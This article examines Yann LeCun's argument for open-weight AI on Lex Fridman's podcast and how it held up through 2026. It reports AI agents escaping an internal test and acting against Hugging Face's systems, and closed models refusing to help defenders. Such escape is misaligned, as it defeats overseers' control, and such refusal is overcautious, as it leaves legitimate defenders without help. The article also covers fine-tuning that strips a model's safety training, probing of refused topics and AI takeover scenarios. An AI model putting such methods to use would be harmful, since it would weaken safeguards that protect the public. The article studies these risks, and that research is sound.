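# Yann LeCun's case for open-source AI on Lex Fridman Podcast #416

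## The episode and its setting in March 2024

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind present-day artificial intelligence (AI). On 7 March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme of long interviews with scientists and public figures. LeCun argued that people will soon get nearly everything they read through AI systems, and that control of those systems by a few companies is a greater danger than any other posed by AI. He proposed building AI on models that anyone can download and adapt. He also rejected scenarios in which AI escapes human control.

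LeCun made his name at AT&T's Bell Labs in the late 1980s with convolutional neural networks, a design that lets computers recognise images. Banks adopted his system for reading handwritten digits, and at one point it processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, as Smith (2025) recounts in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*. He has taught at New York University since 2003. In December 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to found its research laboratory, FAIR. He ran FAIR until 2018 and then became chief AI scientist. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), a statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he said that in this post he set research directions and advised on strategy but did not develop products or policies.

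LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the three have since disagreed about the dangers of AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence warning that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun called that risk "preposterous" in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*.

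The podcast episode, number 416 and LeCun's third, lasts about two and three-quarter hours. By the timestamps in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the first hour and a half is technical. LeCun explains there why he thinks today's chatbots cannot reach human-level intelligence, and describes the systems, trained on video, that he would build instead. The case for open models runs from about 1:34 to 1:58 and takes in political bias, Meta's business and biological weapons. At 2:08 he turns to the people he calls "AI doomers", who expect AI to take over. He comes back to concentrated power at 2:26, and the conversation closes at 2:46 after a long comparison between AI and the printing press. (The chapter times on the episode's own page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, run about seven minutes later.)

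Fridman was a friendly host who opened by praising Meta for releasing its models and ended by thanking LeCun for it. He raised objections, including that an AI could talk anyone into anything and that there could be a sudden breakthrough like the atomic bomb, but nobody who holds the fears LeCun dismissed took part in the conversation to press them.

### Base models, fine-tuning and weights

LeCun's argument rests on how companies make large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can answer questions and carry out tasks because they are trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun explained that engineers take a text, blank out some of the words and train a neural network to predict the missing ones. If the network receives only the text before the gap, it learns to predict the next word, or more precisely the next token, which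 is a word or part of a word.

The network can never be sure of the next token, so it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Training pushes up the probability of the token that really came next. Since the total is fixed, the others go down. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole is a product of these single predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

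P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The model writes an answer by drawing a token from its distribution, adding it to the text and repeating.

LeCun said the usual training text is about ten trillion tokens, roughly everything public on the internet, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to read. Training on it produces a base model, a general system that is very expensive to make and has not yet been adapted to any particular job. Fridman mentioned a video in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, talked of 350,000 Nvidia H100s. Few organisations can buy that many of these chips, which companies use to train base models.

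Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards and is much cheaper, adapts the base model to a language, a task or a set of values. LeCun described two ways to do it with human help. In one, people write good answers and the model trains on them. In the other, people rate several of the model's answers, and engineers train a second, smaller network to predict the ratings, then adjust the LLM until its answers get high predicted ratings. A company can also fine-tune a model on its own documents. LeCun's example was a publisher that wants customers to be able to ask questions about any of its thousands of books.

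Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that guide its behaviour, as NonZero Newsletter explains. Anyone who has the weights has a working copy of the model. The owner of a closed model (LeCun says "proprietary") keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only as a service, so it can monitor how customers use the model, change it or block someone's access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it without asking the developer, who cannot recall the copies.

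LeCun and many others call such models "open source", though they don't meet the term's strict definition. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, pointed out that a model's openness depends on its code, weights, documentation, data and computing power, and that people use "open source" loosely for various combinations of these. Llama 2, the LLM that Meta released in July 2023 and LeCun's main example on the podcast, was only partly open. Meta let most people use it commercially for free, but any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for a licence, and no one was allowed to use the model's output to improve other LLMs.

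In October 2024, seven months after the episode, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to supply the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama 2 does not qualify, because Meta restricted its use and released neither the training data nor a full account of it, so the accurate term for it is "open-weight". The difference matters little for most of LeCun's argument, since fine-tuning requires the weights but not the original data. It matters more for transparency, which he also asked for when he spoke to Fast Company Middle East in 2023.

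### The occasion

Fridman brought up open models by describing a scandal over Gemini, Google's LLM. Google had just released a new version, and users had found that it produced historically false pictures. Fridman mentioned a Black George Washington, and LeCun added Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. Fridman considered it more serious that Gemini had refused to discuss or depict Tiananmen Square or the "Tank Man", the lone protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. The Chinese government censors his picture. People had begun to ask who decides what an LLM may say. LeCun had answered on social media that open source was the solution, and Fridman invited him to explain.

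LeCun was fairly mild towards Google when he explained what had gone wrong. He said that models pick up the biases of the text they train on, and that developers' attempts to counter those biases can produce falsehoods that offend other people. Fridman suggested that the result reflected the left-wing leanings of technology workers. LeCun disagreed, saying that a big company must avoid offending many of its customers, so it makes its product "safe, whatever that means", and can easily overdo this. Fridman also read out a post from the same day by the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed the pressures on large technology firms, from employees and activists to Congress, and doubted whether they could offer such products at all. LeCun agreed with much of the list.

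Fridman asked about Llama 3, Meta's upcoming release, which had no announced date. LeCun promised bigger and better versions of Llama, followed in some later generation by systems that plan and understand the world. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024.

Governments were deciding what to do about open weights. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, sent Biden a letter setting out its concerns, and Press Herald named several heads of start-ups among the signatories. The order also led to a public consultation on models with widely available weights, run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) dates the announcement of the consultation to 26 February 2024, which was ten days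 before the episode came out. In its notice, the NTIA raised the concern that malicious actors could fine-tune such models for harm at ever lower cost. Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* (2024) described the American debate as a continuation of the one over the European Union's AI Act. When LeCun complained on the podcast about people who want AI "under lock and key", he was taking a side in this policy debate.

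### LeCun's stake and his earlier statements

LeCun was also taking the side of his employer, Meta. A February 2024 profile in TIME quotes Zuckerberg telling investors that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build other people's innovations into its products. The same profile reports that Meta had just moved LeCun's research team into the part of the company that builds products. LeCun was open about the commercial side, telling Fridman that giving the base model away does not hurt Meta's ability to earn money from it.

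LeCun had been making this argument for some time, and little in the podcast was new. In June 2023 he said that the companies backing licences for very large models wanted to quash open-source competition (Fortune, 2023). Later that year he signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which drew more than 1,800 signatories and called it naive at best to think that only tight proprietary control of AI can protect society. In an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, he gave a shorter version of much of the podcast argument, including the comparison with a diverse press and the example of orangutans, which he cites as proof that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate.

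LeCun made the case differently to the Senate in September 2023. He told the senators that not every model can or should be open source and that closed models have a role, a concession he barely makes on the podcast. He also argued that open release would help the United States stay ahead of its adversaries and build AI on American values. He told Fridman almost the reverse, that openness matters because other countries should not have to depend on a few companies on the American West Coast. Both claims can be true, but he changed the emphasis to suit his audience.

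LeCun was defending his own work less than his title suggests. GZERO Media reports that Zuckerberg came round to LeCun's view on openness before Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. In LeCun's account, retold in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated the release of Llama 2 every week, and he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued "vehemently" for it until Zuckerberg agreed. But LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with building the models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

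In a November 2025 post he went further and said that he had not worked on Llama at all. According to the summary in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025), a small FAIR team in Paris built the first version, Meta's product organisation built the next three, and his own contribution was to push for the release of Llama 2. These accounts all come from LeCun, who gave them after Llama 4 had disappointed and he had fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership, so he had some reason to distance himself from Llama. They do fit his view on the podcast that LLMs are useful but not a path to human-level intelligence.

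Since the episode, LeCun has left Meta, which has become less open, and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). He founded the company to continue the research he prefers to LLMs, and he still argues for open models.

### The argument in outline

LeCun made his points in the order in which Fridman's questions called for them. Put in logical order, they run as follows.

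1. AI assistants, the systems that people question in ordinary language, will soon mediate almost all of everyone's dealings with the digital world and will hold the store of human knowledge.
2. No assistant can be free of bias in everyone's eyes, so people need many different assistants, for the same reason that a democracy needs a free and diverse press.
3. Only a few companies can afford to train a base model, so this diversity can come about only if some of the best base models are open and other people can fine-tune them.
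4. Open models add little to the danger from criminals and hostile states, because an LLM gives a would-be weapon-maker hardly more than a search engine and a library do, and because well-meaning people will have AI at least as good as their opponents'.
5. AI will not escape control and take over, because it will improve gradually, will have no drive to dominate unless someone builds one in, and will carry guardrails (limits on what it will say or do) that engineers correct as they go.
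6. To lock AI up for the sake of safety would therefore bring about the greatest danger of all, a few companies in control of what everyone reads and learns, and so AI must be built on open platforms.

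## Would open models keep information diverse?

LeCun made nearly all of this part of his case between 1:35 and 1:43, in one long answer to Fridman's question about Gemini. He began with bias, then discussed the press and AI assistants before turning to open models.

### Why one assistant would not be enough

At 1:37:58 in the podcast, LeCun said that AI assistants will mediate every interaction people have with the digital world, though in the same answer he also said "a lot of our interactions". He said the change had already begun and pointed to Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Wearers can look at a monument and ask about it, and LeCun expected the glasses to translate menus and conversations too. He thought search engines would become systems that answer a question and then perhaps offer a reference. The weaker claim, about many interactions rather than all of them, is enough for his argument.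 If most people read an assistant's summary and few open its sources, the company that builds the assistant has a large influence on what they learn, however varied the sources are.

The glasses also show a problem with his remedy, because people tend to use whichever assistant comes with a product they already have. In April 2026 Meta introduced a closed model, Muse Spark, and according to *Life After Llama* (2026) it planned to put it into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the glasses. People may be able to download a different assistant, but Meta decides which one the glasses use.

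At 1:36:23, LeCun said that nobody can build an unbiased AI system. He said this would remain true even if engineers solved every technical problem, because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". If a company pushes a system one way, some people will call it biased, and if the company pushes it back, others will. He allowed that some facts are indisputable, but this exception covers more than he acknowledged. For example, anyone can check that a man stood in front of the tanks in 1989 and that a model refuses to describe him. Some assistants can also be more slanted than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. A company could also train a single assistant to set out several positions on a disputed question, though LeCun could fairly reply that the company would still choose which positions to include.

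LeCun's answer to AI bias, at 1:37:08, is modeled on the one liberal democracies found for newspapers, a free and diverse press. He says nobody should get all their information from one source, and that science too advances when people disagree and argue their way to a consensus. This is a good argument against a monopoly, but it is less clear that many assistants would do for public debate what many newspapers do. An editor can read a rival paper and rebut it in print, while conversations with an assistant are private, so nobody else sees a false or slanted answer and corrects it.

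Fridman raised a related worry at about 1:53, saying that it could "divide us even more" if voters on the left and on the right each choose their own model. LeCun replied that AI needs some limits, as free speech does, and that developers could build a minimum set of guardrails into every open system and leave each community to add its own. Such guardrails deal with toxic or dangerous output, but they don't stop people from choosing an assistant because it agrees with them. Those people would miss the arguments with opponents that LeCun's comparison with science depends on.

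### India, Senegal and France

LeCun turned to economics at 1:38:53. He said AI assistants will hold "the repository of all human knowledge", and a handful of companies on the American West Coast must not control it. But only a few companies can afford to train a good base model. If some of the best models are open, he argued, citizens, charities, companies and governments can fine-tune them on their own data to create many different assistants. He gave three examples from his own conversations.

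One was India, where a founder of Infosys, an Indian information technology company, was funding a project to fine-tune Llama 2 to speak all 22 of the country's official languages. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, had already released a Hindi model built on Llama 2 in December 2023. Since then the Indian government has funded base models built in India. According to *From Proposals to Products*, a review of the programme by the Indian think tank IMPRI, the government had an initial shortlist of 67 proposals in April 2025 and chose Sarvam among the first developers. It added eight more that September, including BharatGen, a state-backed project, and the first public models came out in February 2026. BharatGen planned to cover all 22 languages by the end of that year, according to BABL AI's *India Launches BharatGen*.

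LeCun's former colleague Moustapha Cissé wanted LLMs that speak Senegal's local languages, so that people could get medical information in a country with very few doctors. His start-up is Kera Health Platforms, which the transcript prints as "Co-Kera". LeCun described this as something Cissé was trying to do, so the example shows demand for open models but doesn't show that they had met it.

LeCun overstated the case when he said of both projects that "you can't have any of this" without open platforms. OpenAI had worked with Iceland's government in 2023 to improve how well GPT-4, a closed model, handled Icelandic, and it sold fine-tuning of some closed models. But a customer of such a service depends on the model's owner, who can raise the price, withdraw the model or decline a language with too few speakers to justify the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example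 of te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for the language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them.

LeCun said the French government will not accept three West Coast companies controlling its citizens' "digital diet." France already had its own supplier, Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. Two of its three founders had worked on the first Llama at Meta. In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

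India and France thus have the local alternatives LeCun hoped for, but largely because local developers trained their own base models. More organisations can do this than he suggested. Mozilla also mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Developers in these countries evidently did not think adapting a model from Meta was enough.

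### How far fine-tuning can change a model

Fine-tuning adds little to a model's original training, so a model fine-tuned in Hindi or Wolof might still reflect the assumptions of the English-language internet. It might also keep the original developer's restrictions on which topics it can discuss.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler, Gandikota and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the subjects a model avoids. The researchers wrote the opening words of a model's reply so that the model would continue by listing those subjects, which they then used to make new prompts. They checked the method on Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, and recovered 31 of its 36 refused topics within 1,000 prompts. They then tested Llama 3.3 and two models derived from it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had fine-tuned one for reasoning. On sensitive subjects,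 that model tended to skip its reasoning and give answers that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line. Perplexity, an American search company, had trained the other to be free of such censorship. It passed the test, but some of the refusals came back when the researchers ran a compressed version, of the kind people use on smaller machines.

This mostly supports LeCun. An American base model took on Chinese censorship through fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning removed nearly all of it, so a base model's politics do not determine the politics of models built on it. But it took a well-funded company to remove the censorship, and users of the compressed version would have had no warning that the removal was incomplete.

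Values seem to be harder to change than refusals. The evidence comes from Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared open model across several countries, with LeCun as chief science adviser. Its organisers continued training a model on text grounded in a particular culture. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that the model then answered surveys about values differently, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A developer who tested a national model only with questionnaires would therefore think the training had worked. This is one early result, and more data or a different kind of training might do better. It matters for LeCun's argument because he told Fridman that open platforms would give people AI systems that differ in "language, culture, value systems".

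### Which models people use

LeCun ended his answer by predicting that the vast majority of AI systems will be built on open platforms, which he called the "inevitable direction of history". By August 2026, open-weight models had a majority on at least one service. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that they handled 56% of that month's tokens on a gateway run by Vercel, an American cloud company, which software developers use to send requests to many different models.

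Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* counted 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a similar service, in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion, or 53%. Not all Chinese models are open-weight, so this figure is only a rough guide to the share of open models.

Both services cater to developers who like to switch between models, so their figures leave out people who open ChatGPT or Gemini directly and companies that buy straight from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Tokens are also a poor measure of how many people a model reaches, because one program that rewrites code all night can use more of them than thousands of people asking about the news. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who collects data on open models, calls all the existing measurements "incredibly imprecise". In *How big is the open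 model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026), he was still asking whether the market for running open models is negligible compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. The prediction may be coming true for software that developers build, at least on some platforms, but these figures can't show whether it is coming true for the assistants that the public talks to, which matter most to LeCun's argument.

Wide use of open models also doesn't guarantee that the models are diverse. On OpenRouter, six models from one country carried more than half the traffic, and two DeepSeek models had held first and second place for five weeks. Developers also don't seem to choose open models mainly for their point of view. According to Kitson, Vercel's index emphasized value for money, and the average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. Developers could build a very large number of cheap applications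 on a few base models that they hardly alter. LeCun's prediction would then come true without producing the free and diverse press he wants.

### Who supplies the base models

In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute the idea that open AI spreads power. They accept that open releases can let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that a few large companies still control the computing power, the data, the human labour behind the data and the standard development tools. A company that releases a model also benefits because developers everywhere learn to build things that fit its products, and it can use their improvements for free.

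LeCun said much the same about Meta, though he saw nothing wrong with it. From 1:44:36 he explained how a company can give away a model that cost billions. Meta, he said, earns its money from services funded by advertising or by fees from businesses. A small pizza restaurant, for example, might pay for an LLM that takes orders over WhatsApp. He argued that Meta has to build the model for its enormous user base anyway, so it loses nothing by sharing it. If an outside developer makes something useful with it, "we can just buy it from them". He added that people had downloaded Llama 2 millions of times, that thousands had sent in ideas for improving it, and that thousands of businesses were building on it.

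Fridman asked whether competitors could use the free model to sell the same services. LeCun agreed that they could, but thought Meta's existing customers would protect the company. His reasoning shows that releasing a model did Meta little harm while it sold advertising rather than access to models. But it gives Meta no strong reason to keep releasing models once that changes, and it doesn't commit Meta to doing so.

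After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta spent $14.3 billion in June 2025 on 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the new organisation's first model, or disclose even its number of parameters. It gave selected partners a preview of a programming interface to the model, which *Life After Llama* described as a step towards competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Many developers who had built their projects on Llama now had no successor to move to.

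LeCun had left by then. He told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was going, and has since said he left because of research, not openness. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he recalls that Meta spent 2025 trying to catch up with its rivals on LLMs because it believed scale would produce human-level AI, a belief he does not share. The systems he wants to build will also be used first in factories and engines, and Meta has no business in those areas.

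Meta then partly returned to releasing open models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*). On 15 October it published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), this version has 816 billion parameters and can run on two of Apple's high-end desktop computers.

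Muse Spark Open's license is stricter than Glimmer's. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that anyone may adapt the model for free, but products built on it must carry a label with the model's name, and nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to Kitson's article on Muse Spark Open, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. LeCun had argued that some of the *top* systems must be open, which Meta no longer promises.

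Meta's change of mind did not defeat LeCun's argument, because other companies, most of them Chinese, also supplied open models. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the front-runners. In Meta's own comparison, all three beat its Muse Spark Open on a coding test, but Muse Spark Open came first on a test of using software tools. Western suppliers include Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab.

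The leading open models now come from China, which is awkward for LeCun. The podcast's conversation about open models began with Gemini's refusal to discuss the Tank Man, whose picture the Chinese government censors. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, according to The Next Web, LeCun said that the West had lost its credible open platform when Meta stepped back from Llama, and that a political decision could restrict the Chinese models overnight. Such a decision could not take back weights that people had already downloaded, but they would get no newer versions, and an old base model soon loses its value because the field moves so fast.

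### Project Tapestry

LeCun proposes that many countries train the base model together. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026, the same day that Meta unveiled Muse Spark. When he spoke to Fridman in 2024, LeCun was content for a few companies to train the base models as long as they released them. He now objects to that arrangement too, because most of the world downloads the result but "almost no one shapes the process."

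Each partner in Tapestry keeps its data and trains on its own computers. All of them start from one shared set of parameters. A partner trains its copy for a while on its own data and sends the changed parameters, but none of the data, to a central server. In the simplest version the server averages them. With K partners, whose copies have the parameters w₁ to w_K, the new shared model is:

w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K

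The server sends this model back to everyone, and the cycle repeats. At the end, each partner may fine-tune a version that it alone owns. LeCun thinks the result could beat closed models because governments, companies and archives hold much valuable data that they would never give to an AI company but might use in this way.

The first results came out on 1 September 2026. BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia and sites in Sydney and Virginia trained models together without moving any training data. When the organisers halved the number of merges but kept the total training the same, the result was about a third worse. This is a serious constraint because each merge means sending a full set of parameters around the world, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions of them. The Indian site also had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and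 took in only a couple of its partner's updates. A poor country's contribution could be lost in the same way, even though including such countries is much of the point. Training did continue at the other sites when one dropped out.

Sharing the training does not remove all central control either, because somebody has to choose the starting model, run the server and decide how much each contribution counts. The AI Alliance says it wants governance that all partners trust, and in September it was still setting up the first version. It plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money. In the meantime, it plans to start with an existing open-weight base model, which means relying on one of the companies that already make them.

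## Are the dangers overstated? Misuse and loss of control

LeCun's case for open models depends on their being safe enough to release, as well as on the diversity he hopes they will bring. He argued to Fridman that criminals and hostile states gain little from open models and that AI will not escape human control.

### Weapons

At 1:55 Fridman asked whether an LLM makes it easier to build a biological weapon than a Google search does. LeCun said that more and more studies suggest an LLM doesn't help people who already have a search engine and a library. He added that following instructions is harder than getting them. He said that 50 experienced engineers with a precise list of steps for building a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen engines before one worked, and that building weapons takes the same kind of practical skill.

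LeCun named no studies, but two had come out in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reports an experiment in which small teams spent seven weeks planning an attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an LLM. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students did written tasks, with half of each group using GPT-4 as well as the internet. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically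 significant, but each comparison had only about 25 people on either side, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Fridman also alluded to a paper on the social impact of these models, probably *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). The paper called for researchers to measure marginal risk, the harm a released model makes possible beyond what search engines, books and existing tools allow. It found that for most kinds of misuse, the existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk. LeCun treated missing evidence of a danger as evidence that there was none. He was also wrong to say that nobody has ever used biological weapons. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and in 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people.

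LLMs have since become far more useful for the written part of the work. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, a closed model, people who used it to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help novices (*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical laboratory problems, which require the kind of know-how LeCun thought LLMs lacked. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

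Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that analysts overrate hands-on skill as a barrier, since determined people without formal training have managed difficult technical projects before. The most direct test so far favours LeCun. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt hands-on laboratory tasks that together resemble work with viruses. Only 5.2% of those with LLMs completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The LLM group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's (uncertainty range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished in either group that the trial is a poor guide to what trained biologists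 or newer models could do. But it suggests that laboratory work was still a real obstacle in 2025, even though LeCun's claim about information no longer held.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could act on its results because it controls who uses Claude, whereas the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control permanently. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but users can train the refusals away. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes using fine-tuning to do this to Llama 2, LeCun's main example, for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning is also how the Indian and Senegalese developers in LeCun's examples would teach a model their languages.

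The minimum guardrails that LeCun wants in every open system depend on objective-driven AI, his design for systems that plan their output by optimising a stated objective. He spoke of these systems as a future possibility, saying "if we eventually have" them (1:54). Even then, anyone with the code could edit the objective. His proposal would stop accidents and casual misuse, but not determined users, the kind that worries people most.

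O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard that is harder to remove in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed texts relevant to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a user with a good search tool could get around much of the protection. Researchers were still developing safeguards of this kind in July 2026, according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

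### "My good AI against your bad AI"

On misuse, LeCun also argued that well-meaning people will have AI at least as good as their enemies'. When Fridman imagined an AI that could convince anyone of anything, LeCun said it would first have to get past the target's own AI assistant, which would discard its messages the way a spam filter discards junk mail. At 2:28, he said more generally that bad people won't have "superior technology to the good people".

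The best models are closed, which gives defenders who can use them a head start over anyone relying on open ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven months. The head start is awkward support for LeCun because it is short and would disappear if the leading companies released their best models. Neither analysis measured biology, but if it follows the same pattern, open models will be able to do what worried Anthropic within a year of the closed ones.

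Defenders can't always use the better model, either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (LLM-based systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an internal test and took about 17,600 actions against the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that closed models had refused to help his team respond because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead used a version of GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). Delangue has a business interest in open models, but the incident is a real example of what LeCun had discussed only as a hypothetical.

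Defenders need more than AI as good as the attackers' when a fix takes time to reach users. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before every user has the update, and Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested what an attacker could do in between. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. It did so autonomously in a controlled test, and the browser has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

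A wave of critical software vulnerabilities that October led Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, to reconsider his position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called it the moment when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize", though he took the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working. LeCun was more optimistic at an event in Seoul that month, where he said that AI may come to favour defenders because they have more resources and share information more openly, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). That is plausible for software, since a company can send a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. It is much less plausible for biology, because even if an AI designed a vaccine in days, people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

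### Will AI try to take over?

At 2:08 Fridman asked LeCun why he thinks the "doomers" are wrong. Few of them responded to the episode itself. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, responds directly but consists mostly of quotations and checks of LeCun's figures. Its author disagreed with parts of the interview and found LeCun "articulate / thoughtful". The more detailed replies come from people who addressed the same claims elsewhere.

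LeCun said that superintelligence won't arrive in a single event. He expects engineers to first build systems about as clever as a cat, then improve them and learn to add guardrails along the way. Many groups will do this at once, he argued, so well-behaved systems can police a rogue one. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, had already accepted much of this picture but didn't find it reassuring. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Even that gradual takeoff would be much faster than recent growth, which doubles output roughly every twenty years. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described people handing more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, until nobody can correct the systems. This could happen without any single machine taking the world by surprise.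 LeCun himself expects people to leave most of their dealings with information to AI assistants, which would bring that situation much closer.

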